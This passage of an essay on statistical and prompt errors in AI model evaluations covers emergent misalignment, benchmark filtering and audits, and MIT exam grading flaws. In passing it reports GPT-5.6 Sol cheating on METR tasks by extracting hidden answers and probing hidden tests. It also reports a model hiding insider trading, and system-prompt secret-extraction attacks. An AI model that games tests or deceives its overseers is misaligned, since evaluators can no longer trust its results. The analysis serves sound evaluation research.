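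A good argument for publishing striking examples anyway is that if a harm is bad enough, it matters that it can happen at all. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 100 times in a million, and a safety team that waited for a precise estimate might lose months. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for pointing out possible dangers, and that releasing a rough result early is sometimes right when models change every few months. But they think the field puts too much weight on speed. They also reject the argument that the stakes justify accepting any evidence of scheming, saying that letting the importance of a conclusion affect how one judges the evidence leads to groupthink.

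Both sides can have most of what they want. A researcher can publish an alarming transcript together with the number of runs it took to get it, and people can agree that the chance of a disaster is 1% while disagreeing about how much to worry. Some researchers already limit their claims. Those who showed a model hiding insider trading from its manager described their single scenario as an existence proof and said that it didn't support conclusions about likelihood. But Summerfield and colleagues observe that people who cite such work often leave out the caveat.

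They single out research on emergent misalignment for better practice because the researchers pre-registered part of their analysis, committing to it before they saw the results. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans.

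Their abstract reports such answers in "as many as 50% of cases", which is the figure for GPT-4.1, the most affected model. The rate for GPT-4o was 20% on what the article calls "selected" questions, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

The team's original test set can be used to check how much that selection matters. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes one file of 24 prompts, which are open-ended questions and versions of them that ask for an answer in a code-like format, and another of 48 pre-registered questions on subjects such as medical advice and vulnerable users. If the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers less often on the second file, the difference would indicate how much the choice of questions had raised the headline rate. The 2026 article gives the rate only for the selected questions, so its 20% is not a measure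 of the rate across ordinary conversations.

Picking revealing questions can exaggerate how often the fine-tuned model misbehaves, but it doesn't undermine the main finding, because it can't explain why other models didn't behave similarly on the same questions. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to them. Models that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, did not show similar behaviour either.

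## Selection of test items and of the answers that count

Test items can favour one result even when every run is published. In the summer of 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Some news outlets asked in their headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

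One test asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The right answer was always "yes", so the test could not distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that says yes to everything. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers (numbers that have divisors besides 1 and themselves) from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime", and the June version nearly always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and were "equally awful" at the task.

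The arithmetic is simple. If a model says "prime" with probability $q$ whatever number it receives, and a share $r$ of the test numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is

$$rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

On a test made only of primes, $r=1$ and the accuracy is $q$. A model that says "prime" 97.6% of the time scores 97.6%, and one that says it 2.4% of the time scores 2.4%. On a balanced test, $r=\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the accuracy is 50% for every value of $q$, so the 95-point fall disappears even though the model has gone from almost always saying "prime" to almost never saying it.

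### The revised study

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that October, adding 500 composite numbers to the test and citing the critique. GPT-4's accuracy on the new test was 84.0% for the earlier version and 51.1% for the June version. As Narayanan and Kapoor had described, the June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its score is about what guessing would give. But the earlier version's 84.0% is far too high for a model that calls every number prime.

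Chen and colleagues drew their composites uniformly from all those in the range. But Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and removed any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 900 of the nearly 17,000 composites in the range, roughly 5%, pass that filter.

About two thirds of the composites in a uniform draw, by contrast, are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime has an expected score of 83.7% on the revised test, almost the same as the March version's 84%. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on last digits, but it makes the 84% weak evidence that the model could test whether a number is prime. Its written reasoning is also inconclusive. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers, judged the logic mostly sound and found seven of the conclusions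 correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model typically listed the divisors it needed to try and then gave a conclusion without trying them.

The revised study does give good evidence of a change in behaviour. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, but its average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction to reason, the gap in accuracy between the versions narrowed, with 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. The change was a real problem for anyone whose software depended on the written reasoning, whether or not GPT-4 had ever been good at identifying primes.

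Giving the same answer every time can also produce a misleading score when there are more than two possible answers. In another of their tests, GPT-4 had to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) The June version answered "one" most of the time and scored 35.2%. Much of that score depends on how many of the chosen intervals contained exactly one happy number.

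### Tests built from a model's failures

Nothing suggests that the researchers picked primes to make the June version look bad. Some test developers, however, deliberately choose questions by how models answer them. Once most models score above 90% on a test, the test can no longer separate them, so the developers of a new test may throw out every question that current models can answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred academic subjects, is a prominent example. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the exam's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and its contributors, describes the procedure. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models. It went forward only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than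 random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions passed and went to expert reviewers, who narrowed them to 6,000 candidates and then to the final set.

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the resulting benchmark and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers say the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute even the few successes to randomness between runs, which is another example of regression to the mean. They also warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

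Researchers can use a test screened against models, such as Humanity's Last Exam, to track improvement over time, but it is much less suitable for comparing models with people. The organisers write that the low scores highlight a marked gap between models and human experts, but they screened the questions only against models. If a model and a human expert each get 80% of a pool of questions right, and their mistakes fall on unrelated questions, keeping only the questions the model missed lowers its score to zero and leaves the expert's at 80%. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam may well have been real, but these scores can't show how large it was.

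The filter also biases comparisons between models, as Alexander did when he tested the newer GPT-3 only on items the older one had failed. A model that wasn't used to screen the items can score higher than one that was, even if it is no better, as long as it makes mistakes on different items.

### How the filter collects wrong answers

The answer key of a large test usually contains some errors. A capable model will nearly always be marked wrong on the items with these errors, because its correct answer doesn't match the key. If developers keep only the items the model was marked wrong on, they keep almost all the faulty items and discard many of the sound ones.

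Take 1,000 candidate questions, of which 5% have wrong keys, and a model that happens to match a wrong key 2% of the time. It fails 49 of the 50 faulty questions. If it solves 60% of the 950 sound ones, it fails 380 of those, and the faulty questions make up 49 of the 429 that remain, or 11%. If it solves 90% of the sound ones, only 95 remain, and the faulty share rises to 34%. In general, with a share $e$ of wrong keys, a chance $m$ of matching a wrong key and a success rate $s$ on sound items, the faulty share after filtering is

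$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)(1-s)}$$

| Sound items the model solves | Sound items kept | Faulty items kept | Faulty share of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 49 | 5% |
| 60% | 380 | 49 | 11% |
| 80% | 190 | 49 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

When a test keeps only the items that a screening model gets wrong, a better model leaves a larger share of faulty items, unless reviewers catch them afterwards. If the model solved every sound item, only faulty ones would remain.

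FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's organisers then checked for themselves and put the figure at 18%.

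Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, several of them on its Qwen models. They confirmed 668 questions as correct, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but they are not all wrong. The uncertain ones may be fine, and some revisions only corrected the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

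The test results from Zhai and colleagues allow a better estimate of how much of the exam they changed. On the text-only questions, seven models scored between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points higher on the corrected exam than on the original. On just the items whose question or official answer had changed, the same models gained between 30 and 40 points. If the whole gain came from those items, dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed items gives their share of the exam, which is 26% for five models and 24% and 29% for the other two.

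These figures of 18%, 26% and 29% all lie between the 11% and 34% of the invented example. The organisers' log allows another rough check. If each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate question and 5% had wrong answer keys, about 3,430 faulty questions would have passed the filter, which is 26% of the 13,000 that did. The agreement is partly luck, because nobody measured the 5%, the reviewers presumably removed some errors, and contributors could alter a question and try it again, so there were fewer questions than attempts.

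The 2% is also a guess. On the uncorrected versions of the revised items, the seven models scored between 8% and 20%, partly because a badly worded question can still have the right official answer. But raising the 2% to 15% lowers the 34% in the example only to 31%.

The filter could have produced error rates like these, but the audits don't prove that it did. Weak reviewing could also explain them. The Decoder reports that the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. Both explanations could be true, since a filter that concentrates errors does the most damage when reviewers miss them. Telling them apart would require an audit of the questions that the filter rejected because the models answered them correctly. If wrong answer keys were just as common among those questions, the filter would not be the cause.

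Correcting the errors left the order of the seven models essentially unchanged but narrowed some of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking to 1.8. The corrections also changed how much progress the models appeared to have made. In the exam's preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. The best model that Zhai and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 40.4% on the original questions and 48.2% on the corrected ones, so faulty items accounted for most of its shortfall from 50%.

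### When auditors check only the failures

Audits also have selection problems. Zhai and colleagues chose questions for closer review by having several models attempt each one eight times and flagging extreme disagreement with the official answer. This is a sensible way to direct experts' time, and statistical searches for faulty items use the same idea, but it misses items where the models all give the same wrong answer as the answer key. The auditors are therefore more likely to find errors that lowered the models' scores than errors that raised them, which may explain part of the gain in scores.

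An audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows the effect on a headline number more clearly. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and has to write a fix, which hidden test programs then check. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep 500 that looked fair.

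OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

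In 49 of those, the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task was to add support for Python type hints to a diagram-drawing tool, but its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three. The remaining seven had other flaws.

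OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had difficulty with them. This selection favors flawed problems, since a model has difficulty with problems that no fair attempt can pass, so the 59% flaw rate among the 138 shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers' judgments are right, that is a minimum, because nobody in this audit reviewed the other 362.

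Those 362 problems probably contain more flaws. A model that has seen the original fix in its training data can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that version 4.1 of the software had introduced it. Tests that are too lenient would also be more common among the problems o3 solved, since a wrong fix can pass them.

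A modest random sample would narrow the range considerably. If engineers reviewed a random 50 of the 362 and found no flaws, a flaw rate above about 6% among the 362 would be implausible, and the total for the benchmark would lie between 16% and 21%.

Even the minimum of 82 flawed problems is enough to support OpenAI's decision to stop reporting the score. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had already risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, leaving little room for genuine improvement. A model that scored above 83.6% might have done so because it had seen the answers.

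OpenAI recommended that developers use another test, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a review found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Because the 30% is a share of all the test's tasks, it should be compared with the minimum of 16%, not with the 59%. On that comparison, the replacement may have been worse.

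### Refusals and unreadable answers

Even when the items are sound, some answers may go unscored. The model may refuse the question, reach its token limit before giving a final answer, or reply in a format the grader can't parse. Researchers must then decide whether to keep those items in the denominator of the score.

Consider a test of 200 items on which a model gives 150 readable answers, 120 of them correct. Its score is 80% of readable answers. If all 50 missing answers would have been wrong, it is right on 120 of 200 items, or 60%. If all of them would have been right, the figure is 170 of 200, or 85%. With $n$ items, $a$ readable answers and $c$ correct ones, the share of all items that the model gets right lies between

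$$\frac{c}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c+(n-a)}{n}$$

Unlike a confidence interval, the first model's range of 60% to 85% won't shrink with more test items if a quarter of the answers are always unreadable. Suppose a second model gives 200 readable answers and gets 150 right. It scores lower than the first model (75% to 80%) if researchers count only readable answers, but higher (75% to 60%) if they count every item. Since 75% lies inside the first model's range, the results don't show which model would have given more correct answers.

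A score of 80% on the available answers is a fair estimate for all the items only if the missing answers would have been right about as often. That assumption is reasonable if answers are missing because a server failed at random moments, but much less so if they are missing because they were too long, as sometimes happened when GPT-3.5 counted happy numbers in the study by Chen and colleagues. Longer answers tend to go with harder problems, so dropping them would tend to raise the score.

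The same study contains two cases where unreadable answers largely determined the result. In one, GPT-4 had to answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, using the software package LangChain. The March version scored 1.2% and the June version 37.8%. The March version had worked out, for example, that two politicians were both Democrats, but its reply was not in the format LangChain expected. LangChain returned an error message, which counted as a wrong answer.

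The other case was the programming test that Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised for ignoring whether the code was correct. In the revised study, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%. After Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, the share rose from 52% to 70%. Part of that rise could be chance because the test had only 50 problems, but the formatting caused the entire fall.

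The 10% figure is useful to a company that feeds GPT-4's output straight into its own software, because code the software can't read is a failure for that purpose. The 70% figure is more useful for judging whether the model can program.

Refusals raise the same question. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 a hundred sensitive questions that it was not supposed to answer directly, so a refusal counted as a success, whereas on a medical exam it would count as a failure. On their survey of 1,506 opinion questions, a refusal is neither, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1% in June. If 60% of its June answers had matched the majority view among the public, the share across all the questions could be anything from 13% to 91%, depending on how it would have answered the rest. The questions it did answer were probably not typical, since in the published example GPT-4 declined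 to answer because the question was subjective.

### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can also pass a test by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this problem in June 2026 while trying to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve writing software. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

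METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. The estimate depends heavily on how these runs are counted.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
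|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR warned that none of these time-horizon estimates is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, a much wider spread than in the example with 200 items. A percentage can change only by the share of answers in dispute, but a time horizon has no upper limit and depends heavily on the model's results on the longest tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks, so the upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

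METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which is right if the claim is that the model can complete the task as set. It may underestimate a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting the runs as successes instead measures how good the model is at getting a pass by any available means. Even 11.3 hours is not a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success under all three treatments.

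METR therefore relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR also believes that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

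## When the text sent is not the text intended

Choosing items fairly and counting every run won't help if the software sends the model the wrong text. This is the most clear-cut wrong-prompt error, because a researcher who saw the exact text the model received would immediately say they had meant to send something else. Correcting it only requires fixing a bug, whereas a prompt that is sent exactly as written but tests the wrong thing requires rethinking the test.

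These errors are easy to make because researchers rarely type out whole prompts. A script assembles each one from parts, such as the instructions, the worked examples, the question and the chat template. A researcher can write every part correctly and never look at the assembled text.

### Six ways to build the wrong prompt

The table shows how six faults could spoil the question about the price of twelve pens.

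| Fault | Text intended | Text sent | Usual effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled variable | "Question: Pens cost 2 euros for three. How much do twelve pens cost?" | "Question: {question}" | Large fall |
| Swapped arguments | "You are a maths teacher. Answer this question: How much do twelve pens cost?" | "You are How much do twelve pens cost? Answer this question: a maths teacher" | Fall, sometimes small |
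| Lost part of a long input | A ten-page price list, then the question | The first eight pages of the price list | Fall |
| Missing or doubled template marker | The question, then one marker that opens the assistant's turn | The question with no such marker, or with two | Fall, of varying size |
| Chat format given to a base model | "Question: How much do twelve pens cost? Answer:" | The question wrapped in markers that the model never met in training | Fall |
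| Answer leaked through a worked example | A solved question about pencils | A solved question about the same twelve pens, ending "8 euros" | Rise |

One missing character can leave a variable unfilled. In Python, a common language for evaluation scripts, a programmer writes a placeholder in curly brackets and puts an "f" before the opening quotation mark so that the program fills it in. Without the "f", the model receives the placeholder itself on every item. With no question to answer, it scores about zero on open questions, or near chance if the prompt still includes the answer options. Ordinary typing errors are milder and often do no harm, though in 2020 a stray space was enough to make GPT-3 miscount the jurors.

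The direction of the error also depends on what counts as success. In a safety test where the model should decline dangerous requests, "What is your question?" is a harmless reply, so the same bug that produces a score of zero in arithmetic could produce a perfect score for safety.

Swapped arguments occur when a programmer passes two values to a function in the wrong order. If both values are text, the program runs without an error. The model still receives all the information, so a capable one may infer what the researcher wanted.

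Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, and evaluation software may impose a lower limit. Inputs that exceed the limit lose text. The software may cut from the end, which removes a question placed last, or from the beginning, which removes the instructions first. Accuracy usually falls, but it can rise on items where the right answer is that nothing is wrong, because a model can't wrongly report a problem in a passage it never received.

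If the template marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Markers can also be doubled, often because two pieces of software each add the one for the start of the text. The model then reads a sequence that rarely or never appeared in its training, and the effect varies between models. Template faults can also make a chat model look less safe, because it learned to refuse harmful requests in conversations that had the proper markers.

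A base model has never learned what chat turn markers mean, so it may write both sides of a conversation. The grader then extracts the answer to a question the model made up.

Leaked answers raise the score. The effect resembles contamination, but the answer is in the prompt instead of the training data, so anyone who has the prompt can find it. However, researchers are less likely to look for a bug when their model scores 95% than when it scores zero, so the errors that remain at publication probably favor the result they hoped for.

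### GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum

A well-known case from June 2023 combined several of these faults. In *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 could answer every question in a test drawn from MIT's degrees in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). They had collected 4,550 questions, with solutions, from the homework and exams of 30 courses, and the test was a random selection of 288 that didn't depend on images.

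GPT-4 solved 90% of these at the first stage. Zhang and colleagues then retried only the questions it had got wrong. They added the three most similar questions in their collection, with solutions, as worked examples, which raised the total to 93%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the total to 95%, asking it to criticise and improve its own answers raised it to 97%, and asking it to answer as various experts raised it to 100%. GPT-4 also graded the answers by comparing each one with the official solution.

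Within days, three MIT undergraduates, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a critique. They had first doubted the method and then the questions. Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT-4 Can't Get an MIT Degree* (2023) reports that they found ten questions nobody could solve from the information given. There were 288 questions in total, so a legitimate score could hardly exceed 96.5%, and the perfect score was a sign that something had gone wrong.

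Much of the students' evidence came from the study's code, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reproduced in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023). The article also describes some of the unsolvable items. One was worded as a variation on "problem 2" and asked for a comparison of the weights of two disks, but problem 2 was missing. Another was a statement with no question.

**Leaked answers.** The students wrote a script that found the longest run of characters a test question shared with each of its worked examples, and divided it by the length of the shorter text. In many cases the overlap was nearly total, and some worked examples repeated the test question word for word, followed by its solution. When a collection contains duplicates, searching it for the most similar questions is likely to produce such overlaps, because a question's closest match is its own copy. The students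 counted 14 duplicates among the 288 test questions.

The leak is the study's most embarrassing fault, but it could account for at most the last ten points of GPT-4's score. The study introduced the worked examples only after GPT-4 had reached 90%.

The code for the first stage took a role for GPT-4 to play and then a question, but the researchers' script passed them in the opposite order. The prompts therefore had the exam question after "You are" and the name of an expert after "Question:". 新智元 points out that this affected every zero-shot prompt.

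This fault would tend to lower accuracy, which makes the 90% harder to explain. GPT-4 may have recognised the question despite its odd position. But according to Wccftech, the students believe the swap produced confused replies that nobody could grade properly. If so, the grader must have passed some answers it shouldn't have.

Other results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest a lenient grader. They gave GPT-4 one attempt at each of 3,825 question parts from the wider collection. It got credit for 79% of the 879 parts that came with an image and for 89% of the 147 parts whose official solution was an image, although the zero-shot code sent GPT-4 only text. The 89% is hard to believe, even though some of those questions may have been answerable from their wording and GPT-4 could have described a diagram or written code to draw it.

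**Retrying with the answer key.** The script tried three expert roles for each question. For each role it sent up to three different prompts, stopping if the grader accepted an answer. If the grader rejected all three, the script asked GPT-4 to criticise its answer and try again, up to twice. A question could produce up to 15 graded answers, and it counted as solved if the grader accepted any of them.

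The grader had the official solution, so each rejection passed on a little information from the answer key that a student in an exam wouldn't get. The second round of criticism made this explicit by asking GPT-4 for feedback on "the following incorrect answer".

The loop is also a form of selection, because the grader's marks determine which answer counts. About 16% of the test was multiple choice. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random each time has about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 15 tries.

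The grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 54% chance of accepting at least one of 15 bad answers. Its mistakes on one question would probably be related, which would make the figure lower, but a question without a solution could still be marked "solved" this way.

A rule like pass@10 is legitimate when the claim allows for repeated tries, as when a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. Zhang and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 could meet the requirements for an MIT degree, and that claim does not allow for repeated tries.

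### What the students' rerun adds

Chowdhuri and colleagues reran GPT-4 on the test with zero-shot prompts and no retries, and began marking the answers by hand. By the time of their update, they had marked 96 answers, about a third of the set. Roughly 58% were correct, 32% were incorrect, and the rest were either mostly correct or belonged to invalid questions.

If the 96 questions were a random sample, a 95% interval for the share of correct answers would be about 48% to 68%. Even counting every doubtful case as correct gives about 68%, far below the 90% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their first stage. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives the students' result as 62.5%, which would barely change the comparison.

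The regrading was preliminary, as the students said. They shared the marking with volunteers who had PhD-level expertise and had contacted them after reading the critique, and they hadn't yet double-checked the marks. The 96 questions may not have been typical of the 288. The students had changed both the prompt and the grader, so the gap of about 30 points doesn't measure how lenient GPT-4's grading was. Measuring that would require marking by hand the answers that Zhang and colleagues had already collected.

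On 24 June, three MIT professors who were among the paper's 15 authors published a statement. In passages quoted by Wccftech, they said that Iddo Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many of his co-authors and after being told of problems that needed correcting. They ended the statement by saying that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree.

Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The withdrawal notice gives a different reason, that the team had no permission to release the data or the model they had trained on it. Armando Solar-Lezama, one of the three professors, said Drori had assured him that the instructors had given permission, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), a summary of an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education.

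The professors' last line goes further than the evidence. The study's faults remove the reason to believe that GPT-4 could complete the curriculum, but they don't prove that it couldn't. The students were more careful. 新智元 reports that Chowdhuri said he was criticizing the method, not claiming that language models couldn't pass MIT's exams.

Another result in the paper seems to come from a formatting fault. Zhang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-30B, a base model, on 500 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the ReClor dataset. It scored 15%, although guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Poor reasoning alone would leave a model near 25%, so the most likely explanation is that the grader could not read the format of many of its answers.

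After fine-tuning on the MIT questions, the same model scored 46%, and the paper presents this as better performance on a test of logical reasoning. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format. Such an effect can be large. GPT-NeoX-20B scored at chance on science questions until researchers stopped asking it to choose a letter.

### Truncated inputs in security research

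The students could find the faults in the MIT study because they had its code and data. Readers of many other papers have only the description to judge from. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues judged 72 papers about language models and computer security this way. They presented the results in February 2026 at NDSS, a leading security conference. The 72 were all the papers they could find on the subject from eight major conferences in 2023 and 2024, so the review describes older practice than its date suggests.

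Fifteen researchers looked for nine kinds of problem. Two of them assessed each paper independently, then discussed their differences. Their agreement was moderate, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They found at least one problem in every paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of these problems.

The reviewers found confirmed or likely truncation in 24 of the 72 papers. They judged that it affected all of the work in 14 and part of it in four, and that it was likely but unconfirmed in the other six. Ten of the 24 mentioned the problem. Disclosure helps readers interpret the results, but the results still come from a model that didn't receive the full text.

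The reviewers also found problems with prompts in 23 papers. The category includes prompts with the wrong delimiters for a model, prompts too vague for the task, and the use of one fixed prompt for every model, so 23 is not a count of implementation errors. A researcher would immediately reject a prompt with the wrong delimiters but might defend a fixed prompt as the fairest way to compare models.

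Evertz and colleagues then looked more closely at truncation in vulnerability detection, where a model reads a piece of software and decides whether it contains a security flaw. Of the 15 papers on this task, eight used at least one model with a context window of 512 tokens or fewer. The team took three public collections of code and counted the tokens in every function labelled as vulnerable. (A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job.)

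About half of the vulnerable functions were longer than 512 tokens. The share ranged from 42% in the Devign dataset to 65% in PrimeVul. In one real case, the line that caused the flaw came after the first 512 tokens. A model limited to those tokens could not have found the flaw, and a grader would have marked it wrong for correctly judging the code it received to be harmless.

The case study measured how long the functions were but did not test how much truncation changed any model's score. That change also depends on where the faulty line falls in each function. Suppose a model detects 80% of flaws when the faulty line is in its input and flags 10% of functions when the line is missing. If half the functions are too long, its detection rate could be anywhere from 45%, if all of them lose the faulty line, to 80%, if the line always comes early enough to be kept.

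Evertz and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on the problem, because recognising a flaw often requires code from outside the function. That is reasonable for the amount of relevant code that is missing. But the share of functions cut short is not a lower bound on the share of flaws that become undetectable, because a function can lose its last few lines and still contain the flaw. Running the same model on complete and shortened versions of each function would show how much truncation lowers the score.

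### Separating template faults from other differences

Anyone can download an open model's files, so several organisations may offer copies under the same name. If two copies behave differently, possible causes include a template fault and quantization, which means storing each of the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory.

Evertz and colleagues tested copies of open models from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. They put a secret key in each copy's system instructions, told the copy to keep it confidential, and tried 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against two models from 2023.

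| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 15.5% | 58.2% | 4.0% | 29.6% |
| 8-bit | 14.3% | 63.3% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Not quantized | 18.2% | 19.4% | 6.1% | 11.2% |

With 1,000 attempts per copy, chance can't explain a gap as large as that between 14.3% and 63.3%. Loss of precision is also a poor explanation, because 8-bit storage usually changes a model's behaviour only slightly, and Ollama's 8-bit copy of CodeLlama revealed the key a little less often than its unquantized copy.

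A template fault could produce such a gap. The order to keep the key secret was in the system instructions, and if a copy's template failed to mark them as instructions, the model might have given them less weight. But the two sources may also have used different quantization methods or default settings, and the experiment wasn't designed to separate these causes. Showing that the template was responsible would require changing only the markers in a single copy, with its precision and sampling settings fixed.

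A commercial model may change while its name and the prompt stay the same. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the success rate was 4.6% on one and 16.1% on the other. A researcher who recorded only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could easily mistake such a difference for a fault in the prompt.

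## When the prompt tests something other than the claim

A prompt can also reach the model exactly as written and still not support the conclusion, because it tests something else. This second kind of wrong-prompt error leads to longer arguments than a bug does, since the researchers chose the wording on purpose, usually for a reason.

An evaluator can check whether a prompt tests the claim by writing down the claim and the conditions it covers, such as who is asking, what information the model has, what the model is free to do and what form its answer takes. The evaluator can then check whether the prompt adds a condition, removes one or contradicts one. A mismatch matters only if it could change the result, and finding that out usually takes a second run with a different prompt.

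Whether a prompt is right or wrong depends on the claim being tested. Suppose an evaluator asks a model what twelve pens cost and tells it to reply immediately with only a number. This prompt works for testing whether the model can supply prices to a shop till that accepts only numbers. But a wrong reply is weak evidence that the model can't do the arithmetic, because the prompt kept it from working out the answer in writing.

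Some instructions undermine almost any claim about a model's ability or character. If a task is impossible, every model will fail it. If an instruction is ambiguous, a model may follow a reasonable reading that the grader marks as wrong. A leading instruction produces the behaviour that the researcher then reports. For example, a researcher may instruct a model to reach its goal by any means, then conclude that the model is ruthless.

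### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York tested it on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

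The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians assigned each of the 60 resulting vignettes to a level of urgency:

- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

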